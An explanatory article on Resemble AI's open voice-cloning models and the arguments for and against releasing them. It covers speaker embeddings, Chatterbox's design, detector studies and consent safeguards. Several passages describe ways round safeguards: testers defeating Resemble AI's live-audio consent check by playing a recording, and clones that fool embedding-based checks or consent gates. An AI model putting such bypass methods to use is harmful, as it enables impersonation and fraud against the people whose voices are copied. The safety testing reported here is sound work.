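# Zohaib Ahmed, Resemble AI's open-source voice models and the risk of misuse

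## What Resemble AI released and how the models work

Resemble AI makes software that produces and detects synthetic speech. Zohaib Ahmed, its chief executive, co-founded the company in 2019. It sold voice cloning to businesses for most of its history, and it also published voice software that anyone could download and run for free. Its best-known free release is Chatterbox, a family of models that speak any text in a voice copied from a few seconds of recording. In August 2026 Resemble AI stopped selling voice generation to new customers and turned to deepfake detection, but it left the free models online.

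Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into spoken audio. Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to generate speech that sounds like them. This used to take hours of studio recordings and separate training for every new voice. With zero-shot cloning, the user supplies one short clip and the model imitates the voice with no further training.

Resemble AI has offered such models both as a hosted service and with open weights. In a hosted service, the model runs on the provider's computers, and customers send in text and get audio back. The provider can ask customers who they are, keep records and cut off anyone who abuses the service. With open weights, the provider publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, and users run the model on their own machines. The provider then cannot see what they make or take the model back. Resemble AI calls its free models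 open source, although for Chatterbox it published the weights and the code to run them but not the training code.

### Resemblyzer: a voice as 256 numbers

Resemble AI's earliest free release grew out of a master's thesis that Corentin Jemine defended at the University of Liège in June 2019. In *Real-Time Voice Cloning*, Jemine (2019) rebuilt a cloning system that Google researchers had described a year earlier without publishing their code, and released the first public implementation. According to the news log of the *Real-Time Voice Cloning* repository, by 20 August Jemine was working on Resemblyzer, a separate package for the part of the system that turns a voice into numbers. Resemble AI hosts Resemblyzer on its GitHub account, and by 2022 Jemine was referring to "our team at Resemble.AI".

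The package *resemblyzer 0.1.4* takes a recording of speech and returns a list of 256 values, called a speaker embedding (Jemine, 2023). No single value stands for pitch or accent. The embedding is useful because two clips of the same person give lists that point in nearly the same direction, whatever the words, while clips of different people do not.

That property comes from the training method, which Wan, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Generalized End-to-End Loss for Speaker Verification*, developed at Google for checking whether a voice belongs to an enrolled user. Each training step takes 64 speakers and 10 clips from each. The network turns clip $i$ of speaker $j$ into a vector $\mathbf{e}_{ji}$ of length 1. Averaging the vectors of speaker $k$ gives a centroid $\mathbf{c}_k$, a kind of voiceprint. The method then scores every clip against every centroid:

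$$S_{ji,k} = w \cdot \cos(\mathbf{e}_{ji}, \mathbf{c}_k) + b$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The network learns $w$ and $b$ along with everything else, starting from 10 and −5. A softmax turns a clip's scores into probabilities that add up to 1, one for each speaker, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that falls on the right speaker:

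$$L(\mathbf{e}_{ji}) = -S_{ji,j} + \log \sum_{k} \exp(S_{ji,k})$$

The original paper misprinted this last formula, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge on their project page. When the method scores a clip against its own speaker, it leaves that clip out of the average, since otherwise the clip would partly match itself.

Two dimensions are enough to see it work. Suppose Anna's other clips sit at (0.96, 0.28) and (0.96, −0.28), and Ben's at (0.28, 0.96) and (−0.28, 0.96). Anna's centroid then points along the horizontal axis and Ben's along the vertical. A new clip of Anna lands at (0.8, 0.6). Its cosine with Anna's centroid is 0.8 and with Ben's 0.6, so with the starting values of $w$ and $b$ the scores are 3 and 1. The softmax gives Anna a probability of $e^3/(e^3+e^1)$, about 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. Had the clip landed at (0.6, 0.8), nearer to Ben, Anna's probability would have been 0.12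 and the loss 2.13. Training adjusts the network to shrink that loss, which pulls Anna's clips towards Anna's centroid and pushes them away from Ben's. The example also shows why $w$ is there. With $w=1$ the well-placed clip would earn Anna a probability of only 0.55, because cosines differ by too little to make a softmax decisive. ($b$ shifts all the scores equally and cancels out of this version of the loss.)

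Wan and colleagues tested their network on 1,000 speakers who were not in its training data and measured an equal error rate of 3.55%, against 4.13% for their previous method. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts impostors as often as it wrongly rejects the real person. The 3.55% figure is for Google's model, trained on about 36 million private recordings. Resemblyzer uses the same method with different weights.

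The embedding was originally designed for speaker verification. Jemine suggests building a profile from 5 to 30 seconds of speech and rejecting any new recording whose similarity to that profile falls below a threshold. Resemble AI later built a commercial product on this, *Resemble Identity*, and advertises enrolment from four seconds of audio.

Detecting fake speech works the same way, with a suspect recording in place of a caller. In the package's demonstration, Jemine compared six real and six fake utterances with genuine recordings of the speaker, and the threshold misclassified one of the twelve. The README, the introductory page of the repository, calls this detection "modest". The method also requires a genuine recording of the speaker for comparison.

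Voice cloning uses the embedding as an input. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which Jemine's thesis reproduced, describes a system that does this. Jia and colleagues froze a speaker encoder of this kind and fed its output to a second network that converts text into a mel spectrogram, a chart of how much energy a sound has at each pitch from moment to moment. A third network, the vocoder, turned the chart into audio. The system could imitate a voice it had not been trained on from a clip of about five seconds. Listeners rated the similarity of those clones to the real voices at 3.28 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.67 for pairs of genuine recordings of one person and 2.25 for pairs from two people of the same sex. Jia and colleagues warned that people could use the technique to impersonate someone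 without consent, and reported that the generated voices were still easy to distinguish from real ones.

The software that checks a voice and the software that copies one share a component, which limits the checking. A clone that reproduces everything the embedding captures will pass a test based on the embedding. Jemine notes in the README that developers can use the encoder as a training signal for other models, which would include models that learn to score well on it. Voice-cloning researchers still use Resemblyzer to measure how close a clone comes to its target. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) lists it among three encoders for this purpose.

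### Resemble Enhance

Resemble Enhance cleans up speech recordings. Ahmed announced it on 14 December 2023 in *Introducing Resemble Enhance* (2023), giving podcasts and archive restoration as its main uses. The repository, *Resemble Enhance* (Resemble AI, 2023), carries the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, and includes the commands for training the model from scratch. The company's voice generators were still closed at that point.

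The software works in two stages. A denoiser takes the spectrogram of the noisy recording and predicts how far to turn down the volume and how to correct the phase at each point, so as to remove background noise and keep the speech. An enhancer then rebuilds what the microphone or the file format lost, including high frequencies that the recording never contained. Its first part is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress clean speech into a code and reconstruct the speech from it. Its second part is a network trained by flow matching to move, step by step, from a mixture of random noise and the noisy recording's code to a plausible code for clean speech. A setting called $\alpha$ determines the enhancer's input, which is a mix of $\alpha$ parts denoised spectrogram and $1-\alpha$ parts original.

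Enhancement can affect cloning, though the evidence comes from other tools. *FireRedTTS* (2024) reports a test in which the developers added noise to 40 clean reference clips before cloning the voices. When the noise was as loud as the speech, cleaning the clips first raised listeners' similarity rating from 2.62 to 3.01. When the noise was faint, cleaning lowered the rating slightly, from 3.97 to 3.89. A cleaning tool therefore makes poor recordings of a person more usable for cloning. Enhancement can also help detect cloned voices. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) found that deepfake detectors were more accurate after noisy audio was run through Adobe's enhancement tool.

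### Chatterbox: from text to waveform

Chatterbox followed in 2025 and was the company's first free model that generates speech by itself. On its product page, Resemble AI promised "No API keys, no rate limits, no sign-ups" and asked for a five-second clip of a voice the user has permission to use.

*Chatterbox-Flash* (Seo, Park and Nam, 2026), a paper whose joint first author works at Resemble AI, describes the design. The model first extracts a speaker embedding from the reference clip, using an encoder trained with the loss function of Wan and colleagues. It also cuts the text into short pieces and converts the reference clip into a string of speech tokens. A speech token is an entry in a fixed catalogue of short sounds, and Chatterbox uses 25 of them for each second of audio. The embedding gives the general character of the voice, and the tokens supply an example of the voice speaking.

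A network called T3 then writes new speech tokens. It has the architecture of Llama, Meta's family of language models, and works as a chatbot does, predicting one token at a time from everything before it:

$$P(\text{speech}) = P(y_1 \mid c) \cdot P(y_2 \mid y_1, c) \cdot P(y_3 \mid y_1, y_2, c) \cdots$$

Here $y_1$, $y_2$ and so on are the speech tokens in order, and $c$ is the combined embedding, text and reference tokens. Ten seconds of speech take 250 such predictions. A second network, S3Gen, converts the tokens into sound by flow matching. NVIDIA's *chatterbox-multilingual-tts* (2026) gives the output rate as 24,000 samples per second, so each token becomes 960 samples. Finally, the software adds PerTh, Resemble AI's inaudible watermark.

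The README for Resemble AI's *Chatterbox TTS* GitHub repository credits Jemine's Real-Time Voice Cloning project among its sources, and a later README for *Real-Time Voice Cloning* directs visitors to Chatterbox as its up-to-date equivalent.

The original Chatterbox model has about 500 million parameters, which is small by the standards of current language models. According to the launch README, it was trained on half a million hours of cleaned speech, or 57 years of audio. The company has not said where the recordings came from, and NVIDIA's page lists the collection method as undisclosed. Resemble AI released the model under the MIT licence. Users can adjust how exaggerated the emotion in the speech is, a feature the company presented as a first for an open model.

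### The releases

| Release | Date | Parameters | Languages | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterbox | 2025 (repository created 23 April) | 500 million | English | Zero-shot cloning, exaggeration control |
| Chatterbox Multilingual | September 2025 | 500 million | 23 | Languages beyond English |
| Chatterbox-Turbo | December 2025 | 350 million | English | Faster decoder; tags for laughs and coughs |
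| Chatterbox-Nano | No date on the model card; after Turbo | 110 million | English | Runs on an ordinary processor |
| Chatterbox Multilingual v3 | 10 June 2026 | 500 million | 25, counting dialects | More stable speech, closer voice match |
| DramaBox | 2026, before August | 3.3 billion | Not listed | Acting directed by a written scene |

Several of these releases reduced the computing power needed to clone a voice. Resemble AI cut S3Gen's work from ten flow-matching steps to one for Turbo, according to its *Chatterbox TTS* model card. The company states that Nano produces speech three times faster than real time on eight processor cores, with no graphics card. Nano is also the exception to the promise of no sign-ups, since users have to log in to Hugging Face, which hosts the models, and share their contact details before downloading it.

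DramaBox is a fine-tuned version of the audio part of LTX-2.3, a model from the company Lightricks, so it carries the LTX-2 Community License instead of the MIT license, according to Resemble AI's *DramaBox* page. The user writes a scene with dialogue in quotation marks and describes how the speaker should laugh, gasp or hesitate. The user can also supply a ten-second clip of a real voice. In a launch note on Product Hunt's *DramaBox by Resemble AI* page, Resemble AI's chief technology officer compared using the model to directing an actor.

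Uptake has been large by Resemble AI's own count. When it released Multilingual in 2025, the company claimed over 1 million Hugging Face downloads and 11,000 GitHub stars, according to the summary of its launch post in Plushcap's *Introducing Chatterbox Multilingual*. Resemble AI's *Resemble Text-to-Speech* page later put the totals at more than 10 million downloads and 24,000 stars. Download counts can overstate the number of users, since one developer's automated system can fetch the same file many times. They can also miss users, because anyone may pass on a copy and, according to Turbo's model card, Hugging Face does not track that model's downloads.

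### How good the speech is

Resemble AI most often compares its models with those of ElevenLabs, a leading seller of hosted synthetic voices. The figure usually cited for the original Chatterbox is that 63.75% of listeners preferred it, but the current README gives neither that number nor the design of the test behind it. The listening tests it describes are of Turbo. Resemble AI ran them on Podonos, a platform that collects listeners' judgements of speech, and compared Turbo with ElevenLabs Turbo v2.5, Cartesia Sonic 3 and VibeVoice 7B under identical conditions. Listeners judged overall preference, naturalness and expressiveness. Resemble AI was testing its own product, though on an outside platform with public reports. The results bear only indirectly on misuse, because someone can prefer one voice to another without mistaking either for a person they know.

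Automated tests measure likeness more directly. Seo and colleagues reproduce scores for Chatterbox on two public English benchmarks, where a speaker encoder compares each clone with the reference clip. On one, Chatterbox scored 0.707, while genuine recordings of the same speakers scored 0.690. On the other, Chatterbox scored 0.685 and the genuine recordings 0.734. By this measure the clones are about as close to the speaker as the speaker's own recordings are, so a similarity check like the one in Resemblyzer's 2019 demonstration would have difficulty telling them apart. A clone may also copy the room and microphone of its reference clip, which would raise its score. VoxCPM and OmniVoice, models from other developers, scored higher than Chatterbox on both benchmarks.

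Quality varies widely across languages other than English. In *Chatterbox Multilingual v3*, Jin (2026) reports the company's tests of the June release. For each language, the team generated 100 samples, transcribed them with OpenAI's Whisper model, and calculated the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters as a share of the original text.

| Language | Character error rate |
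|---|---|
| Italian, German | under 0.20% |
| English | 0.65% |
| Hindi, French, Polish, Arabic | roughly 6–8% |
| Finnish | 17.52% |
| Japanese | 21.87% |
| Czech | 32.21% |
| Korean | 70.90% |
| Vietnamese | 75.21% |

Jin advises against commercial use in Korean or Vietnamese and blames a shortage of good paired text and audio. The team had expanded its multilingual training data from 25,600 to 36,700 hours for this version, but that evidently didn't fix the shortage.

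The post's broad ranking of languages probably holds, but its exact figures are not very reliable. It describes the Korean and Vietnamese rates as more than ten times worse than the next-weakest language's, yet they are little more than twice the Czech rate. It also gives conflicting figures for the separate single-language models. The rates for Brazilian and European Portuguese are 3.01–3.77% in the text but 0.35% and 0.38% in the table.

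A high error rate in a language doesn't protect its speakers from having their voices cloned. The error rate measures whether the words come out right, and Jin notes that it leaves out how closely a clone matches its speaker. The model also clones across languages, so a user can take a clip of someone speaking Vietnamese and generate an English sentence in that person's voice.

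## Ahmed's reasons for releasing voice technology

Ahmed appears never to have publicly explained why he released Chatterbox. He has defended sharing tools that identify voices and expose fakes, and has argued that building voice generators taught his company how to detect them. Readers can only infer his reasons for publishing a cloning model from those statements and Resemble AI's product pages.

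### The Senate testimony, April 2024

On 16 April 2024, Ahmed testified to a US Senate subcommittee that was considering a law on election deepfakes. At the time, Resemble AI sold voice cloning only as a hosted service, and customers had to record a consent statement in the voice they wanted to copy.

In *Written Testimony of Zohaib Ahmed, CEO and Founder of Resemble AI*, Ahmed (2024) told senators that the company had "opened up the research" on speaker identification, watermarking and deepfake detection over the previous nine months so that others could deploy generative AI safely. He cited a free detector that anyone could use on a suspicious clip, Resemblyzer, and the weekly incident reports the company had begun to publish. All of these help a listener find out where a voice came from. Ahmed does not argue in the testimony for giving away a model that clones voices. The safeguards he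 describes at most length, such as consent recordings and terms of service, work only while the provider controls the model.

Ahmed supported the bill's labels for AI-generated election content, which he compared to the disclaimers at the end of political advertisements. He also asked for a public database of all such content, and wanted campaigns and officials to watermark every piece of election audio, including candidates' genuine statements, so that voters could check a clip with an app or a website. A certification programme would set standards for the watermarks, and independent experts would regularly try to break them. He proposed fines and legal action for malicious use, and the loss of licences for outlets that knowingly broadcast AI-generated misinformation.

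Some of these proposals would have helped his business, since he named his own watermark as an example of the technology he wanted the law to require. But certification and outside attacks could have exposed weaknesses in any product, including his. The proposals put duties on people who make or broadcast election content, and none would limit who may publish a voice model, so Ahmed could release Chatterbox a year later without contradicting them.

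The company took a slightly different position in its comments to NIST, the US standards agency. Resemble AI's *RFI Related to NIST AI Executive order*, which lists no authors, describes after-the-fact remedies for voice fraud as insufficient and calls for oversight to be "integral to the technology itself". It favors "proactive self-governance" over regulation but grants that rules may help with reluctant providers. The company later applied the idea of building safeguards into the tool to Chatterbox.

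### Chatterbox and the 2025 statements

Resemble AI promoted Chatterbox on quality when it released the model in 2025. Analytics India Magazine's launch report, *Resemble AI Open-Sources Its Voice-Cloning Model, Chatterbox*, leads with listeners' preference for it over ElevenLabs and contains no explanation from Ahmed. The plainest reason on record is in Resemble AI's *Secure with open foundational models*, which says that Chatterbox is open source "because we believe in accessible voice AI". The later launches also emphasize accountability. Resemble AI's *Chatterbox Turbo* page promises voice AI "that's both open and accountable" and bases the claim of accountability on the watermark.

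These lines suggest an argument that nobody at the company seems to have written out in full. Other developers already give away cloning models, mostly without a watermark. A good free model that marks its output by default might draw users away from those, and the watermarks left by honest users would help others tell real audio from fake. Staff seem to believe in the watermark. In *Watermark*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, eugenc33 compared it to carving your initials into a sandwich you are giving away. A Resemble AI employee replied that people could use cloning for fraud and that anyone who disliked the watermark need not use the model. The strength of the argument depends on how many users leave the watermark on.

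Ahmed's name is on one article about open cloning tools from this period, *Best Open Source AI Voice Cloning Tools in 2026*, published in late November (Ahmed, 2025). He listed the benefits for developers, who can inspect the model, adapt it to new languages, avoid licence fees and use other people's fixes. He also wrote that most of the tools lack features such as watermarks, checks that the speaker has consented, and protection against misuse, and that the safety of open-source cloning depends on how people use it.

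The article is a weak defence of releasing Chatterbox. It ranks Chatterbox first among seven tools, but its closing questions and answers state that open-source tools have no watermarking, although Chatterbox does. It treats missing safeguards mainly as a risk to businesses that use the tools and says little about the people whose voices someone might copy. It also uses the missing safeguards to sell the company's paid platform, under a heading about when to "move beyond" open source.

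In December 2025 Resemble AI announced $13 million in new investment. In an interview for SiliconANGLE's *Resemble AI hauls in $13M for its different approach to deepfake detection* (2025), Ahmed answered people who think detection is hopeless with his best-known line: "The only way to fight AI is with AI." The remark supports building detectors but doesn't address whether anyone should publish the generators whose output those detectors have to catch.

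### The August 2026 change of business

On 13 August 2026, Ahmed announced in *Why a former voice AI company went all in on deepfake detection* (2026) that Resemble AI would stop selling voice generation to new customers. The company had launched its newest detector, DETECT-World, the day before, according to a press release in Releasebot's *Resemble Ai Release Notes* (2026).

Ahmed writes that he and his co-founder started the company because game studios needed voices faster than human actors could record them. Early on, they had "a sneaking suspicion" that better synthetic voices would attract more misuse. By the company's own count of incidents, harm from deepfakes then grew, mostly involving images and video. Deepfake detection began as a companion to the voice business and became, in his words, "the thing the world most needed from us".

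Records from before Resemble AI changed its business support part of this account. The company launched its first detector in July 2023 and introduced PerTh the same year, well before it left the voice market. There is less evidence for 2019. The post cites Resemblyzer, which can be used to clone voices as well as to check them. Ahmed's suspicion also makes his release of Chatterbox harder to explain, because it means he expected misuse when he published it.

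The post lists PerTh, Resemblyzer and DramaBox as what the company "built and open sourced" in response to that suspicion. DramaBox is a voice generator that can clone voices, and Ahmed presents it as an example of text-to-speech with a built-in watermark. This is the closest he comes to defending the release of a generator. He does not list Chatterbox, which far more people have downloaded.

| Part of the business | Status in the August 2026 post |
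|---|---|
| Voice generation for new customers | Ended |
| Voice generation for existing customers | Supported |
| New voice models for commercial sale | Ended |
| Chatterbox, DramaBox and the other free voice models | Still free to use and build on |
| Research on voice | Continues, alongside image and video |
| Updates to the open code | Not mentioned |

Resemble AI now presents the free models on a page titled *Voice AI Research Archive*. "Archive" suggests that nobody plans to develop them much further, but Ahmed did not say that updates would stop. The decision may have come quickly, since the company was still moving its paying customers to a newer generation of voices on 29 June, according to its *Upgraded voice flow and deprecation of legacy voices* (2026).

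Ahmed gives no explicit reason for leaving the free models online, but he does take credit for them. He writes that users have downloaded the company's open-source models more than 17 million times from Hugging Face, and that this proves it can build models that stand up to testing by outside researchers. Downloads are evidence of popularity rather than of testing, since most people who download a model never test it. His underlying point is still reasonable, because outsiders can examine published weights much more closely than a hosted service. By the time he wrote this, the company had taken down over 300 old blog posts about voice and audio tools, so some earlier explanations may have disappeared from its site.

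### Does building generators improve detection?

Ahmed's most developed argument is that building voice generators helps a company detect deepfakes. A detector learns from examples, so training one takes a great deal of synthetic speech, and new kinds of generator appear every month. A company that builds generators can make its own examples and knows what traces each design leaves. SiliconANGLE reported that Ahmed called Resemble AI's detector an "inverse generative model". It learns to find the marks that a generator's token-by-token predictions leave in the signal. When a new generator comes out, engineers add or adjust a small component, which Ahmed said took them under an hour, instead of retraining the whole detector.

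DETECT-3B-Omni, the detector Ahmed was describing, is a model with 3 billion parameters that judges audio, images and video. The best evidence on how well it works comes from *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, 2026). The study tests whether the detector's accuracy on speech depends on what is said or who is speaking, because European privacy law limits what a call-monitoring system may process.

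Müller and colleagues used a language model to help write 640 English sentences. Half were ordinary business talk and half were typical of fraud, such as urgent demands for payment. Eight American speakers recorded each sentence, which gave 5,120 genuine clips. For the fakes, the team used eight open cloning models: Chatterbox, Chatterbox-Turbo, two sizes of Qwen3-TTS, XTTS2, E2-TTS, F5-TTS and MegaTTS3. They assigned each sentence to one model and generated it once in each speaker's voice, with a recording of a different sentence as the reference. Each model produced 640 fakes, so Resemble AI's two models, Chatterbox and Chatterbox-Turbo, produced a quarter of the 5,120 total.

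The detector labelled 98.3% of the 10,240 clips correctly. It caught about 99.5% of the fakes and accepted about 97% of the genuine recordings. To compare two groups of clips, the team calculated a 99% confidence interval for the difference between their accuracies:

$$(a - b) \pm 2.576\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{m} + \frac{b(1-b)}{n}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the accuracies of the two groups, and $m$ and $n$ are their numbers of clips. If the whole interval lay within 2 percentage points of zero, the team called the groups equivalent. Innocent and fraudulent sentences easily met this criterion, with accuracies of 98.2% and 98.3%. Speakers from the eastern and western United States also met it, at 98.7% and 97.7%, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.7 points. That interval excludes zero, so the detector probably did slightly worse on western speakers, but the difference was within the margin the team had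 set in advance. The formula treats every clip as independent, although each speaker recorded more than one, so the true uncertainty about groups of speakers is somewhat larger.

The detector did well on fakes, missing about 23. The paper doesn't give a separate score for each generator, but even if all 23 came from a single cloning model, the detector would still have caught about 96% of that model's clips.

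False alarms are a bigger concern for the use the paper describes. Suppose a bank monitors 10,000 calls and 10 of them use a cloned voice. At the study's rates, the detector would probably catch all 10, but it would also flag about 300 of the 9,990 honest callers, so only about one alarm in 31 would be correct. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but let more clones through. Results on real calls could differ in either direction, because the study's genuine recordings were high-quality files and telephone networks compress sound heavily.

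The study has a more basic gap as a test of Ahmed's argument. It includes no rival detector, and no version of DETECT-3B-Omni built by people without experience with generators, so it can't show where the accuracy comes from. Müller and colleagues stress that the detector was not trained on any of these clips, but they do not say that it had never encountered the cloning models that produced them. New clips from a familiar generator are easier to recognise than clips from a generator nobody has studied. Resemble AI had inside knowledge of two of the cloning models, and it lists XTTS, the family to which a third belongs, among the generators its detector covers.

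Three of the four authors, including Ahmed, work at Resemble AI. The fourth works at Deutsche Telekom, which Resemble AI lists among those who trust its product on Product Hunt's *Resemble AI* page. These ties are no reason to think the numbers are wrong, but every author works for either the seller or a company it advertises as a user.

There is little independent evidence of how well Resemble AI's detectors work. The company told SiliconANGLE that DETECT-3B-Omni ranked first on Hugging Face's public leaderboards for detecting fake audio and images. For the newer DETECT-World, Ahmed claims 99.5% accuracy on "public benchmarks" without naming them. *RVCBench* (2026), a test of voice-cloning models, gives full results for nine other detectors and shows how much such scores can depend on the generator. One of them, AASIST, correctly classified 99.83% of clips in the test for one cloning model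 but only 52.17% in the test for another, Spark. Its equal error rate on Spark was 48%, and guessing would give 50%. On a third model, F5, AASIST scored 59.83%, while another detector, HuBERT-ECAPA, scored 98.50%. Resemble AI's steady performance across eight generators is therefore impressive, but it would be more convincing if an outside group ran DETECT-3B-Omni and its rivals on the same clips.

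Even if Ahmed is right that building generators helps, he has defended building them but has not defended publishing them. Resemble AI could have kept Chatterbox private and still learned everything it needed to train a detector. The study provides the basis for a better argument for release. Six of its eight cloning models came from other teams, and Müller and colleagues could use them freely because those teams had published the weights. By publishing Chatterbox, Resemble AI likewise gave every other group that trains detectors a model to use. Ahmed has not made this argument, and the company could have helped those groups with less risk by publishing a large collection of Chatterbox recordings and keeping the model private.

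### The commercial motive

Resemble AI also had business reasons for giving Chatterbox away, and its staff described one publicly. When users asked for the training code, staff replied on the project's GitHub page that the company would not release it for now and would offer fine-tuning, meaning further training on a customer's own recordings, through its paid service. "This helps us pay the bills," they wrote, according to a June 2025 discussion on the forum Hacker News that frontpage reproduces. The passage quoted there does not mention misuse.

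This is a common way to sell software. Developers start with the free version, and some later pay for features it lacks. Echelon, a participant in the same discussion, argued that smaller voice companies had little choice but to release free weights, because ElevenLabs and a few others already dominated the market and nothing else would win developers back. Ahmed's November 2025 article fits the sales explanation, since it recommends Chatterbox for prototypes and the paid platform for finished products.

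Resemble AI held back the training code, but outsiders soon found a way to fine-tune Chatterbox. Echelon offered to bet that nobody would add fine-tuning for at least a year. Another participant replied that somebody already had, linking to the code and to a version of Chatterbox fine-tuned for German, and echelon conceded. In *Fine-tuning Chatterbox on a Low-Resource Language*, pekiskol later described training the multilingual model to speak Slovak, which Resemble AI's own version did not cover. The other good multilingual models pekiskol found had licences that ruled out commercial use. Pekiskol's work is an example of the accessibility the company says it believes in, although it was done by an outsider and Resemble AI had planned to charge for such work.

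Since August 2026, Resemble AI can no longer use its free models to draw new customers to a paid voice service. It can still use them to advertise its expertise to people who buy detectors, as Ahmed did when he cited the 17 million downloads in his announcement.

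## The case against open voice cloning, and the replies

Critics of open voice cloning object to the release itself, whatever the developer's reasons. They argue that a developer who publishes a model's weights can't get them back, and that nobody then checks who is using the model or whether the person whose voice they copy has agreed. They also argue that a licence like Chatterbox's sets no limits on use, and that cloned voices already do serious harm. If all four claims hold, a company that can build such a model should keep it on its own computers.

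Few named critics make this whole argument, and fewer still direct it at Resemble AI, so the case against Chatterbox has to combine points from two groups. Writers on the risks of open weights mostly discuss AI in general, and campaigners against voice cloning mostly target hosted services. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*, for example, describes a petition for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to hold companies accountable if they "operate" cloning products that enable scams.

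### Taking a model back

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the first problem, that developers lose sight of how people use the weights, for open models of every kind. Developers also cannot trace a harmful output to whoever made it, and users can remove safeguards. With the largest models, some of this danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and adapting such models takes expensive hardware and expertise. Hardware does not limit misuse of Chatterbox in this way, because its smallest version runs on an ordinary processor.

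Microsoft has tried to withdraw an open voice model, VibeVoice-TTS, which generates podcast-style conversations of up to 90 minutes. It released the model on 25 August 2025 and announced eleven days later that it had found people using it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", according to the project page for Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). The notice doesn't describe those uses. In an earlier version of the notice, Microsoft (2025) said it had disabled the whole repository until it was confident that "out-of-scope use is no longer possible", a condition no open model can meet. Microsoft later reopened the repository without the text-to-speech code.

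By the time the notice appeared, users had already posted a backup copy. Microsoft's page still links to the weights of a smaller version, and Resemble AI compared VibeVoice 7B with Chatterbox-Turbo, a model it launched that December, in listening tests. The withdrawal probably deterred some casual users, who now have to look for a copy, but it didn't stop people who already had one from using it.

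Defenders of openness reply that outsiders make a published model safer. The researchers behind VoiceCraft, an open cloning model from 2024, argued that collaboration allows people to find vulnerabilities quickly, The Decoder reported. After ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, held back part of a voice model, the user twpc told the company in *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3* that the community could help find and fix weaknesses.

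Releasing code so that others can find and fix its flaws works well for ordinary software, where a vulnerability is a mistake that a patch removes. But a cloning model that copies someone's voice without permission is working as designed, so there is no bug to fix. If the developer adds a safeguard later, it protects people only from users who choose to install the update.

Detection research is a better argument for openness, but developers can support that research without publishing weights. ElevenLabs keeps its models closed but has supplied the detection company Reality Defender with synthetic speech. According to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*, the arrangement added more than 295 hours of audio, and ElevenLabs' output came to make up about a fifth of Reality Defender's training data. However, ElevenLabs chooses who gets the recordings, whereas a university group with no connections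 can download Chatterbox.

### Asking the speaker

Resemble AI's hosted service required a consent recording, but the downloadable Chatterbox has no equivalent. Its code copies the voice in any audio file the user points it to. The README ends with a disclaimer from Resemble AI: "Don't use this model to do bad things."

Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, examined the safeguards of six voice cloning services in March 2025 for *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* Brookman (2025), the staff member who later presented the findings to the Senate, explained in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that the team picked free or cheap products with a range of safeguards, then tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio, as a stranger could.

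Four services, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, required only that the researchers tick a box stating that they had the right to clone the voice, or make a similar declaration. Descript and Resemble AI made cloning harder. Descript required a recorded consent statement, and Resemble AI required live audio instead of an uploaded file. The researchers got round Resemble AI's requirement by playing a recording of the employee from a computer, NBC Miami reported. A Resemble AI spokesperson replied that the company had "robust safeguards to prevent the creation of deepfakes".

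Accounts of Resemble AI's check differ. Brookman told senators that both Descript and Resemble AI made customers speak a specific phrase. If so, an existing recording of the employee should have failed, since it would have contained the wrong words. It passed, which suggests that the version the team tested checked whether sound was coming through a microphone but not what the speaker was saying.

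The test predates Chatterbox by several weeks and covered no open model, but each side can use it. Resemble AI's defenders can cite it as evidence that the safeguard missing from Chatterbox was never strong, because custom clones on the hosted service cost $1 and one of the few companies to require live audio could not enforce the requirement.

Critics can point out that the clone the testers made by playing a recording to Resemble AI's service was not a "compelling" impersonation, according to IT Brew. Audio probably loses quality between a loudspeaker and a microphone, so even a weak check can make the clone less convincing. Chatterbox avoids that loss because it reads the original file directly. A hosted service also links each clone to a customer account, and the provider can tighten a weak check for everyone at once. Consumer Reports itself held that "imperfect safeguards are better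 than none", according to Biometric Update.

Consumer Reports recommended seven measures to the companies. A downloaded copy of Chatterbox fares poorly against them:

| Recommendation | Downloaded Chatterbox |
|---|---|
| Confirm the speaker's consent, for example with a unique script | No check; developers can add one to their own apps |
| Collect card details, names and email addresses | No payment or account, except a login to download Nano |
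| Watermark the audio | On by default |
| Offer a tool that recognises the company's own output | Yes, the free PerTh detector |
| Block clones of celebrities and politicians | None described in the README |
| Block phrases common in scams | None described in the README |
| Consider supervising cloning instead of offering it as self-service | Not possible |

Developers who build on Chatterbox can restore some of this. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) presents a "voice consent gate" whose sample sentences name Chatterbox. A language model writes two new sentences for the speaker to read into a microphone. The first names the cloning model and states the speaker's consent, and the second, about something like the weather, supplies more varied sounds. Cloning starts only if speech recognition finds that the spoken words match the text, and it uses the same recording as the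 reference clip. The gate suits companies that want to behave well, but anyone running Chatterbox at home can leave it out.

Open cloning can also weaken the consent checks on other voice-cloning tools. Hugging Face admits that its consent gate is "not foolproof", because someone could generate the consent sentence with another text-to-speech system, and Consumer Reports noted the same weakness in Descript's check. Chatterbox, like other open cloning models, can say any sentence in a target's voice, including one that grants permission. Fraudsters who already have a clone may not need a second, but they might use the first to pass a check and make a better one.

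Whether the speakers in the training data consented to voice cloning is a separate question. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026), a study of how models reason about who is speaking, explains that a dataset or copyright licence is not permission to clone the people recorded in it. The researchers had no such permission, so they restricted their synthetic speech to approved non-commercial research. Because the source of Chatterbox's training recordings is undisclosed, outsiders cannot tell what those speakers agreed to.

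### A licence without limits

The request not to do bad things is in Chatterbox's README and is not one of the conditions of its permissive MIT licence.

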